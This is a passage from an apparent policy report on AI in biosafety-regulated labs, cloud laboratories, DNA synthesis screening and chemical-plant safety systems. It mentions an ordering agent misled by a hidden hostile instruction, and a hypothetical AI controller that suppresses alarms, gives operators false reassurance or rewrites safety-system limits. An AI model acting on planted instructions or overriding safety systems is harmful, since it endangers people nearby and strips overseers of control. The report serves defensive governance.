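The regulations don't define "individual", but the word almost certainly excludes software. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an "individual" in patent law must be a human being, partly because that is the word's ordinary meaning. The case concerned a different statute, but the word probably has the same meaning in the security rules, since they require the FBI to check individuals for criminal convictions, which a program can't have. So an AI model doesn't need approval, and no procedure exists for approving one.

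It is less clear whether the person controlling the software needs approval. Suppose an engineer in another city can make a robot inside a registered room pick up a vial. On a narrow reading, he has no access because he can't take the vial anywhere. On a broad reading, he can "use, or manipulate" the agent through the robot, as a technician does with tongs. The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, since he could cause a release without entering the building. But it could require vetting every programmer with a login, and laboratories might then return to manual pipetting, which exposes staff to the agent.

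The rule on passwords has a similar gap. Approved staff may not share with "any other person" the passwords or keycards that give them access to an agent. A scientist who gave her password to an AI assistant would arguably comply with that wording, because the assistant isn't a person, but would defeat the rule's purpose.

The computer-security rules fit AI better because they refer to "users", and a program can have a user account. Each user may see only the select-agent files and applications that its role requires. However, the rules on outside connections and malicious code mainly protect the systems that control entry to the rooms and hold the required records. A robot's scheduling software is not one of these systems unless someone connects it to the locks or the inventory. A laboratory could therefore comply with these rules and still give much less attention to securing the computer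 that controls its liquid-handling robot.

General duties may fill some of these gaps. The laboratory's security plan must be enough to protect the pathogen against unauthorised access, theft, loss or release, whatever the cause. An institution whose AI planner caused a release could hardly defend itself by arguing that the planner was not an individual. These duties give laboratories good reason to be careful, but they don't specify which precautions are enough.

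### Who is responsible when software changes the plan?

The regulations are much clearer about who is in charge. The Responsible Official must be physically present at the site, and a telephone or video link is not enough. The lead scientist, or principal investigator, is "the one individual" who directs a project. Neither software nor a manager who works only from another city can hold either post.

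Neither of them has to approve every step, though. Someone has to apply for an amendment before the laboratory changes its registered activities, but changing an incubation time presumably doesn't require one. Under the July 2026 policy, the lead scientist must halt the work immediately if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. If software runs eight rounds of an experiment overnight and the result of the third should have stopped it, five more rounds may be complete before the scientist reads the log. The policy doesn't specify whether the 24 hours begin when the result appears or when he sees it.

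A committee can't approve every variation of a protocol in advance. If software can choose among five values for each of six settings, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, possible protocols. At ten minutes each, a committee working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to review them. It could instead approve a range for each setting and require the software to stay within it, as the ENEOS algorithm stays within fixed limits.

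Limits on settings offer less protection in biology than in distillation, because an organism can change in unexpected ways while every temperature and volume stays within range. The committee would also need limits on results, such as a limit on a measured property that, when reached, stops the robot until a person has looked at the data. Neither the select-agent regulations nor the July policy requires such limits, but an institution could include them in the plan it sends to the federal reviewers.

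### Britain's approach

British law gives the physical precautions more force. The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 list the measures required at each containment level, and employers must follow them whoever funds the research. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, enforces the regulations, and laboratories must notify it before they first use the more dangerous groups of agents. The law therefore requires the Liverpool laboratory to handle tuberculosis at Containment Level 3, whereas a privately funded American laboratory would mostly be following advice.

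A separate law, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, covers theft and misuse. Its Schedule 5 lists pathogens and toxins whose holders must notify the government. Police can require a site to improve its security and to name the people who have access, and the Home Secretary can order it to keep a particular person out.

An AI planner creates some of the same uncertainty in Britain, because the access rules there also concern people. But the employer's duty to contain the agent applies at every listed containment level and covers many pathogens that are not on the American select-agent list. Britain can therefore hold an employer responsible for a badly supervised robot in more laboratories than the United States can, although neither country has a rule for the software.

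### A robot next door to the suite

Suppose an American laboratory has a registered suite for a select agent and an ordinary room beside it. Staff in the suite treat samples to kill the agent, test that none has survived, and pass the samples out. A liquid-handling robot prepares them for analysis in the ordinary room. An AI planner reads the laboratory's inventory to see which batches are ready and chooses which one the robot handles next.

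Properly killed samples are exempt from the regulations, so neither the room nor the robot needs registration. But if the planner mistakes a treated batch for a tested one and calls for it, a live select agent could end up on a robot in an unregistered room.

| Duty | What the regulations clearly cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The suite, its agents and its activities | Whether adding the planner is a change of activity |
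| Vetting | Staff who can reach the live agent | Whether to vet the planner's operator, who should never handle it |
| Training | Approved staff and escorted visitors | Any training for the operator, or any test of the planner |
| Computer security | Accounts that can read the inventory | The link between the planner and the robot |
| Killing the agent | A validated method, reviewed every year and after any change | Whether new scheduling software counts as a change to the method |
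| Reviewing the experiment | The research project | Each change to the schedule |

If the mistake happened, the Responsible Official would have to investigate the cause and, because the material had already moved, report the failure to federal officials immediately. The regulations are fairly clear about what people must do after the error, but they don't require anyone to check the planner beforehand.

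Updates make the problem worse. Updating an AI model can amount to replacing the operator, because the new version of the planner could behave quite differently without needing the approval and training required of a new employee with access to the live agent. The computer-security rules call for regular updates to the laboratory's information systems, which is sensible for fixing known flaws but can bring in such a change.

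The laboratory could prevent the error with a hatch that stays locked until a vetted member of staff has read the test result and released the batch. The planner would then receive no samples before that release, however early it requested them. The staff member would need enough time to check each batch and would need to see the test result itself, not the planner's summary.

If the robot were moved into the suite, the laboratory would probably have to amend its registration and update its biosafety plan. An unapproved technician who came to repair the robot would need an approved escort beside him the whole time. The regulations contain no equivalent requirement for repairs he made over the internet, and whether he had "access" in that case would depend on how the inspectors interpreted that word.

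## Automated laboratories: checking customers, orders and experiments

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments customers submit remotely. The person or program directing an experiment may never enter the building, so the operator learns little about who is in charge of the work by vetting the people who do. The operator has to use a computer file and a customer account to decide whether to run the experiment. Companies that sell synthetic DNA have faced a similar problem for about twenty years, and most of the checks now offered for cloud laboratories come from that industry.

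### From a protocol to a robot and back

A customer logs in and writes a protocol, which specifies the materials, volumes, temperatures, times and measurements. The laboratory's software checks whether its instruments can carry out the protocol, turns it into commands for each machine and puts it in a queue. The Scientist's *How Cloud Labs and Remote Research Shape Science* explains that the same software coordinates the instruments, the stock of chemicals and the robots. The robots dispense liquids and carry small plastic plates from one instrument to the next. The customer then receives the data and can revise and resubmit the protocol.

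People still prepare and load the chemicals, replace used plates, repair the machines and help new customers get started. Ireland (2022), in *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science — they're here*, wrote that two companies, Emerald and Strateos, in theory let anyone with a laptop and a credit card use a world-class laboratory. In practice it takes longer, because each provider has its own software for describing experiments and customers usually need its staff to help adapt a protocol to the instruments, according to *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year.

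These inconveniences act as an accidental check on customers, because staff learn what an experiment is for before the robots run it. But providers have good commercial reasons to remove these inconveniences, and AI that writes protocols could help them do so.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The best-documented case of a language model directing a cloud laboratory involves OpenAI's GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They gave the model the harmless task of looking for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up bacteria instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the brightness.

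In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, choosing the ingredients and amounts for 78 mixtures per plate. Each mixture went into four wells, and other wells held controls. A program checked each design against written rules about layout, controls, available ingredients and permitted volumes. Enough designs failed that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed. Other software converted the accepted designs into robot commands. The robots mixed the liquids, usually incubated them for 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed the next plates.

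In six months the project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The six main rounds account for 29,527 of the mixtures and 480 of the plates. The ingredients for the cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, about 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and the cheapest recipe yielded 27% more protein per litre.

It's hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5, because the study can't separate its effect from other changes made between the third and fourth rounds. Ginkgo's staff improved the bacterial extract and the DNA template, and the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the best existing recipe. Costs fell and yields rose sharply in the fourth round. The 40% figure also compares GPT-5's recipe with another group's published one, not with what a conventional search program could have found using the same robots.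 When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, it made only six in amounts visible on a standard gel.

GPT-5 was a planner, in the terms used earlier for AI's roles. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, a task the team deliberately kept from GPT-5. Staff also bought the ingredients. GPT-5 suggested so many new ones that staff had it rank them, and then bought those that were commercially available. But no scientist had to approve each plate. When there were more valid designs than the team needed, another language model ranked them in the first three rounds. Designs were chosen at random in the next two rounds, and ranked using a scoring guide written by experts in the last.

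Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, GPT-5 had changed a required volume to make room for other ingredients, which left too much liquid in the wells. The checking program had accepted the design, so the staff added a rule. On the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. Neither mistake could have hurt anyone, mainly because the list of ingredients contained nothing very dangerous. The checks tested whether the robots could run an experiment properly. A laboratory with more hazardous stock would also need to check whether the experiment should be run at all.

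### How many cloud laboratories there are

Estimates of the number of cloud laboratories differ widely. The podcaster Rob Reid spoke of "dozens, maybe a hundred", while a 2025 report by RAND, an American research institute, identified 15 cloud-laboratory organisations worldwide. The forum essay, a reply to Reid, puts the number of commercial services open to outside scientists at "a handful", chiefly Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo. On the writer's tentative reading of RAND's list, most of the 15 are internal platforms that a start-up couldn't hire.

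The disagreement is partly about what to count. A drug company's private automated laboratory may have the same robots as Emerald but accept orders only from employees. The smaller number is the relevant one for whether a stranger could hire a laboratory. RAND's number is closer to how many laboratories an AI agent could direct, but it may be too low, because a liquid-handling robot can cost as little as $16,000 and free software exists to control it.

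Cloud laboratories are best at running one procedure thousands of times with small changes, as Ginkgo did. They are much less useful for delicate, one-off work, where setting up the robots takes longer than doing the job by hand. According to the essay, contract research organisations, whose human staff carry out customers' experiments, are therefore a greater concern for some kinds of dangerous work. The same checks would make sense for both.

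Public money could increase the number of cloud laboratories. NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026) summarizes a bill that would have the National Science Foundation establish a national network of them. NSCEB is a commission that Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security.

### What each check can miss

A supplier or laboratory can check the DNA sequence, the customer or the whole experiment. Sequence screening compares an order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Software can do this in seconds, but it can't tell why somebody wants the DNA, and a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order an alarming sequence. Screening also misses hazards that don't depend on synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, attributes this last point to Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University.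 She considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Customer screening is a supplier's check on who buyers are and whether their purpose is legitimate. It can stop suspicious buyers even if nobody has seen the sequence they order before. It will probably miss a trusted scientist who decides to do harm, because the scientist's job and address are genuine. It will probably also miss an intruder who has taken over an honest customer's account.

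Protocol screening examines the materials, the steps and the result the customer wants. Only this check could show the purpose of an experiment made up of ordinary steps. It also protects the laboratory's own staff, who need to know what is in the machines they clean. However, a laboratory sees only the part of a project that it runs, and there seems to be no agreed standard for what it should flag. The tools are at an early stage. Gault built a hackathon prototype that applies fixed rules to an entire cloud-laboratory workflow and prevents an optional language model from silently overruling them. The design is sensible, but a hackathon project is not evidence that it works on real orders.

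### Designs that are on no list

Sequence screening began with lists of known agents, which work well when the danger comes from a known organism. But a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. AI design tools can propose sequences that don't occur in nature, so a sequence's absence from a list is now weaker evidence that it is safe.

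A study published in Science in October 2025 found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could pass suppliers' screening software in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers had not shown that any of the designs would be dangerous. The companies that make the software distributed fixes before the study appeared, but someone will have to pay for future fixes and check that every supplier installs them.

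A more lasting answer would be to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. Under a 2024 federal framework, American suppliers were due to switch to this standard on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that the government still had not issued the promised guidance. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be toxic or cause disease. If they are right, suppliers can only approximate a standard based on function, even with that guidance, and they need to know their customers as well.

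### Ten bad orders in a million

Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which ten are malicious. Their software flags 95% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The expected number of flags is

$$10\times 0.95 + 999{,}990\times 0.01 \approx 9.5 + 10{,}000.$$

Reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 orders to catch nine or ten malicious ones. These figures are invented, and the true number of malicious orders is unknown, but it is surely a tiny fraction of the total. At half an hour per order, the reviews would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs, which an industry could afford.

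Keeping the reviewers attentive is harder. Only about one flagged order in 1,050 would be malicious, so a reviewer who cleared every order without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, and only planted test orders would reveal that he wasn't reading them. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, the software would flag all ten malicious orders in only about 60% of years ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.6$).

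A customer check could help, depending on how the supplier combines it with the sequence check. Suppose the customer check flags 80% of malicious customers and 10% of honest ones, and its errors are independent of the sequence check's.

| When the supplier holds an order for review | Malicious orders held, out of 10 | Honest orders held, out of about a million |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence check flags it | 9.5 | 10,000 |
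| Both checks flag it | 7.6 | 1,000 |
| Either check flags it | 9.9 | 109,000 |

Requiring both flags cuts the reviewers' work by nine-tenths but lets two more malicious orders through. Holding an order on either flag catches almost every malicious order but would give reviewers more than they could handle. A supplier could reserve the strictest rule for a small class of especially dangerous sequences. The 9.9 figure is also optimistic, because someone who prepares carefully for one check may well have prepared for the other.

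### The law in December 2026

American suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists assembled a working virus from synthetic DNA in 2002. In April 2024 the White House made federal life-science funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. The condition also applied to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

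The replacement, a White House policy called NSTM-6, arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Federally funded scientists must buy RNA and benchtop synthesisers, as well as DNA, from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers with simulated attacks, which would be a way to slip in the test orders that reviewers need. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years.

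Verification is the main improvement, since suppliers used to vouch for themselves. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST may not get the money it needs to carry out its duties. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom Wang quotes, welcomed the change but doubted the funding would arrive. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a heavy workload for biosafety officers at research institutions.

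The policy is stricter than its predecessor about benchtop synthesisers. A machine must not run a job unless verified screening software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gronvall notes that this rule applies only to new machines. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the ones already in laboratories.

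Cloud laboratories are largely outside the policy. The 2024 framework defined them, but NTI's account of the new policy mentions no duties specific to them. A cloud laboratory that takes federal life-science money would have to buy its DNA from a certified supplier, but nobody would have to check the experiment it ran with that DNA. If OpenAI and Ginkgo paid for the GPT-5 study themselves, as seems likely, even their DNA purchases would fall outside the rule. Export controls might apply to some foreign customers, though SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, finds that cloud laboratories pose challenges for export controls too (SIPRI 2025).

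Congress could extend screening to private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would cover every synthesis provider selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) lists no duties for cloud laboratories, but the bill would also order a review of gaps in federal biosecurity powers, which could cover these laboratories. Neither this bill nor its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, had passed by mid-November. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the two bills, include the makers of benchtop machines, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January.

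The bill's prospects may be better than the delay suggests. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make DNA, call for mandatory screening. The DNA companies have a commercial interest in the law, because rivals that skip screening can charge less. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulator, among the risks.

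Rules outside the United States are also unfinished. In October 2024 Britain published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for both groups as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Neither text appears to set separate duties for cloud laboratories. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

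Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, does not expect complete coverage soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out its goals. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants to keep the public from learning which suppliers are weakest, which is sensible but means that outsiders will have to trust whoever runs the tests.

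### Institutions that vouch for scientists

*Know Your Scientist* proposes checking customers earlier, when they seek access to online AI tools that design proteins or genomes, before anyone orders DNA. The scheme is based on banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments.

It has three tiers. First, a scientist applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms his identity and vouches for the project. The company that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust and refuses anyone on government exclusion lists. Second, software screens what the tool produces and passes doubtful results to a person. If a scientist developing an influenza vaccine generates something like a viral protein, the reviewer will probably let him continue, but the same result from someone who claimed to study mitochondria would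 prompt questions. Third, the host looks for patterns over months, such as repeated flags or work that drifts away from the stated purpose, and a person, not the software, decides whether to withdraw access.

Feldman and colleagues concede that the scheme can't control tools that people download and run themselves, and that a state could set up a front institution. A careful insider might also escape notice. The scheme is most useful against a lone individual without an employer, and it leaves a record for investigators. A cloud laboratory could use the same three tiers, probably with better results, because customers can use its robots only through the laboratory.

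The paper predicts that the burden on scientists will be minimal, since most already need their institution's approval for laboratory work. It gives no figures for the cost, and its argument fits a large American university best. Suppose an institution pays someone $60,000 a year to handle the applications and monitoring queries. That comes to $100 per scientist if it has 600 scientists, but $10,000 per scientist at a company with six.

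A host may judge an institution by its biosafety committee, its federally funded research, its compliance record or an existing relationship. A careful foreign laboratory in a poorer country may have none of these. The scheme would let a recognised institution sponsor an outsider, but the sponsor puts its own access at risk, so it has good reason to refuse someone it barely knows. Feldman and colleagues would also treat a refusal to sponsor as a sign of risk, so a scientist could look dangerous merely because he is unknown.

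DNA screening has a similar problem. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) analyses how technical, economic and governance disparities compound over time, and recommends lowering the barriers to entry. The Hindustan Times article proposes that India offer affordable compliance services to laboratories across the Global South. Such local verifiers could help if American hosts and suppliers accepted their verification. Applicants also need a way to appeal, which *Know Your Scientist* leaves to each host. Without local verifiers and appeals, it would be fairer to apply the full scheme only to the few most capable tools and ask much less of users of the rest.

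### When an AI agent places the order

An AI agent can't be a customer in the legal sense, because it can't sign a contract or lose a grant. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes federal guidance that distinguishes between principal users and end users. The guidance recommends that suppliers and intermediaries verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern, not just the customer named on the order. Under that approach, the agent is only a means of placing the order, and the supplier should look for the people or firms behind it.

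Identifying the customer was easy in the GPT-5 study. Ginkgo made the DNA template itself and hired another company, Genewiz, to produce it in quantity. Genewiz's customer was therefore Ginkgo, regardless of what GPT-5 planned to do with the product.

Checking customers is harder when an AI agent places the order. If a scientist's AI assistant orders through her employer's account, the employer is the customer, but the supplier may wrongly assume that she has read the order. If a software company runs one agent for hundreds of clients, the supplier may see a single reputable account and never learn who will receive the DNA. And if a hostile instruction hidden in a document misleads the agent, everyone involved in the purchase may be honest. The customer then rightly passes the check, so the sequence and protocol checks have to find the problem. The model might refuse the instruction, but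 the supplier can't count on that.

A supplier or cloud laboratory could deal with much of this in its terms of service. Account holders who use an agent would have to say so and name a person responsible for its orders. The agent could place routine orders alone. For a flagged order, the supplier would contact the named person through a channel the agent doesn't control and ask what the material is for. If the software flags 1% of honest orders, a laboratory that places 500 a year would get about five calls, few enough for the named person to think about each one.

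## Chemical plants: safety systems that the main controller cannot override

An overheating reactor may leave only minutes to respond, so chemical plants use safety devices that act without waiting for anyone's approval. These devices protect people only if the fault that caused the emergency can't also disable them. This is harder to ensure when one AI model runs the process, advises the operators and shares a network with the safety equipment.

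### Six layers around one vessel

Suppose a reaction in a vessel of poisonous liquid gives off heat, and cooling water keeps the pressure down. Engineers typically protect such a vessel with six layers of safeguards.

| Layer | What it does for this vessel | How an AI controller could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Process design | Keeps the quantity of poison small and the vessel strong | It can't change the steel, but it might run the vessel fuller |
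| Basic control | Adjusts the cooling and the feed from moment to moment | The AI may be this layer |
| Alarms and operators | Warn a person, who cuts the feed by hand | It might suppress an alarm or offer false reassurance |
| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | Closes the feed valve when the pressure passes a fixed limit | It might change the limit, if a network connection allows it |
| Relief devices | Open a spring-loaded valve that vents the vessel | It has almost no way to, because the valve has no electronics |
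| Emergency response | Contains the release and evacuates people | It might delay the warning |

The sensors, logic and valves of an SIS can perform several protective tasks. Engineers treat each task as a separate function and analyze the plant's hazards to decide how reliable each function has to be (Norwegian University of Science and Technology [NTNU], 2024).

A relief valve depends on a spring, much as the weak link in a nuclear weapon depends on a melting point, so no software error can stop it from opening. The valve keeps the vessel from bursting by releasing what is inside. If the contents are poisonous, they may still poison people nearby unless the vent leads to equipment that destroys or absorbs them.

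### What independence requires

Independence means that one protection still works when another, or the main controller, has failed or come under an intruder's control. It matters because engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying:

$$f = f_0 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3.$$

Here $f_0$ is the number of upsets a year, and each $p$ is the probability that a layer fails, given that the upset has happened and the earlier layers have failed. For independent layers, that condition makes no difference, so engineers can use the failure probability they would measure by testing each layer alone. If the fault that caused the upset also disables a layer, that layer's $p$ is 1, and engineers give it no credit for reducing the risk.

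A safety layer can lose its independence by sharing a sensor with the controller. If the controller and the safety instrumented system (SIS) read the same pressure gauge and the gauge sticks at a normal value, the controller lets the pressure rise and the SIS does not act. Running both programs on one computer creates a similar problem, because a crash stops them both.

Shared network access is harder to notice. The SIS may have its own sensor, computer and valve, yet a program with access to the controller may also be able to rewrite the pressure limit. Yearly valve tests won't reveal this, because everything works on the day of the test. Intruders have attacked safety systems before, so the danger is not only theoretical.

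Some standards explicitly require this separation. One in the ISO 13577 series, which covers industrial furnaces, is partly reproduced on the Czech standards site nlfnorm.cz. It requires the protective system's sensors to be independent of the process control system. The two systems may exchange operating information, but only if this doesn't compromise protection. The protective system must also reach its safe state by cutting power, so that a severed cable shuts the furnace down instead of leaving it unprotected.

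The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 shows how two safety layers can fail together without sharing any hardware. A level gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling, so the operators saw a steady reading and received no alarm. A separate switch was meant to act as an independent layer by stopping the flow at a very high level, but it was already out of action when the gauge stuck. Investigators found that nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people.

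### How often a safety system fails

The switch at Buncefield had a dangerous undetected failure, which means that a device can no longer perform its safety function and nobody finds out until the next test or emergency. Engineers therefore rate an SIS by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it won't work when it is needed.

If such failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability that the device has failed by time $t$ after its last test is roughly $\lambda t$. Averaged over a test interval $T$, this gives

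$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

Suppose the rate is one failure per million hours and technicians test the system every year (8,760 hours). The average probability is then 0.0044, or about 1 in 230. Standards sort these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers 0.1 to 0.01, SIL 2 covers 0.01 to 0.001, and two stricter levels each lower the range by another factor of ten. This system is in SIL 2. If the owner waited three years between tests, the probability would rise to 0.013 and the same hardware would meet only SIL 1.

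The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, that technicians repair faults quickly, and that the safety system rarely has to act. If it has to act more than once a year, the standards instead use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. A plant whose new AI controller kept tripping the safety system might therefore have to redo the calculation.

A second, identical valve that could also stop the feed helps less than it would if the two failed independently, because a single cause can disable both, as with the safety subsystems of a nuclear weapon. If the valves failed independently, the probability that both had failed would average about 0.000026. If 5% of failures disabled both, those failures alone would contribute 0.00022, more than eight times as much.

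The formula also doesn't cover software errors. Engineers can estimate how fast a valve will wear out by looking at other valves, but a software error is present in every copy of the program from the first day, and testing the valve more often does nothing to fix it.

### An AI controller in the calculation

As an illustration, suppose the vessel has an upset once in ten years, the operator fails to stop one upset in ten, the relief valve fails once in 100 demands, and the SIS fails with the probability of 0.0044 calculated above.

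| Arrangement | Operator fails | SIS fails | Relief valve fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers independent | 0.1 | 0.0044 | 0.01 | 4.4 in 10 million |
| The AI controller can also disable the SIS | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The operator also relies on the same AI | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |

Giving the AI access to the safety instrumented system (SIS) makes an accident about 230 times as likely. If the operator also relies on the same AI for information about the plant, the risk rises another tenfold, and the relief valve is the only safeguard left. The plant's equipment and staff are the same in every case.

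The lower rows describe the worst case, in which every upset comes with a disabled SIS. Suppose instead that the AI disables it in only 1% of upsets. The average probability that the SIS fails is then

$$0.01 + 0.99\times 0.0044 \approx 0.0144,$$

and the accident rate is about 1.4 in a million, more than three times the original figure. The 1% now contributes more to the risk than all the wear in the valve and the sensor. It is also much harder to measure, since no workshop test produces it.

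An AI controller that causes fewer upsets can make a plant safer, but this doesn't justify connecting it to the SIS, because the plant can have the better controller and keep the SIS separate. In the 1% case, a connected controller that cut upsets to less than a third would leave the plant slightly safer than before. With a separate SIS, halving the upsets would halve the risk. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, also limits how much of this benefit a designer can claim in advance. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, the designer may not assume that it causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year.

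Operators sometimes have legitimate reasons to override a safety system. They may have to bypass a trip while they start a unit or replace a sensor, and an unnecessary shutdown costs money and can create hazards when the plant restarts. Plants usually control bypasses with key switches, time limits and written permission. Letting the AI bypass the SIS would be convenient for these tasks, but the SIS would no longer be independent of the controller.

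A connection that only lets the AI request a shutdown from the safety instrumented system (SIS) is much easier to defend than one that also lets it block a shutdown. With the request-only connection, a faulty model can cause lost production and perhaps some needless restarts, but it can't remove the protection.

### What the standards say about AI

The general standard for electronic safety systems is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, last revised in 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard's part on software lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1. Designers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they can justify it to the assessor. The standard's entry on AI appears to concern AI that corrects faults, so it doesn't clearly settle whether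 a trained network may decide when to shut down a reactor.

IEC 61511 applies these ideas to the process industries. The package that IEC (2026) published in February still contains the 2016 edition, which has no rules specific to machine learning. That edition mainly covers safety programs written in restricted languages and refers designers who use general-purpose languages to IEC 61508. A neural network would presumably also fall under IEC 61508 and its 2010 table.

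A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification on AI among the changes to the first part, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026. The clarification depends on a classification from an earlier document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints unchanged. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

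- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

One product can contain components from more than one class. The ordinary code libraries that a neural network runs on may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

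A 2025 draft of the new edition's first part, which BSI published for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I, but covers Class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, a designer could still apply a safety integrity level to the hardware that runs the algorithm, but this would establish how often the chip fails, not how often the algorithm is wrong. The draft also requires designers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves the security measures to other standards.

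TR 5469 is only guidance, as the certification firm Nemko Digital points out. TS 22440 should go further, since its first part will set requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The specification will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The new IEC 61508 could therefore appear before designers have all of the specification it relies on for Class II.

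TR 5469 also grades AI by its role in the plant. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the SIS has to act. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function so that it has no effect on it. For Class III technology, the document gives no adequate method at any level except D. The AI may keep learning while the plant runs only at level D.

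An AI controller that runs the process will usually change how often the SIS has to act, even if the two aren't connected, which suggests it belongs in level C. On a strict reading, TR 5469 then offers no adequate method for a Class III controller. A more practical reading lets designers assume a pessimistic upset rate, as IEC 61511 already requires, and rely on the separate layers. TR 5469 doesn't settle which reading is right.

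Experience alone can't prove that an AI safety function is reliable, just as it couldn't for an automatic launch system. To show with 95% confidence that the function's probability of failure on demand is below 0.0044, engineers would need about 680 realistic emergencies in a row without a failure. At one emergency every ten years, that would take 6,800 years. A simulator can run that many in an afternoon, and TR 5469 recommends simulation for conditions too dangerous to create on purpose. The engineers must then show that the simulator resembles the plant, especially in the rare conditions for which they have the fewest measurements.

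### A simple monitor around a learned controller

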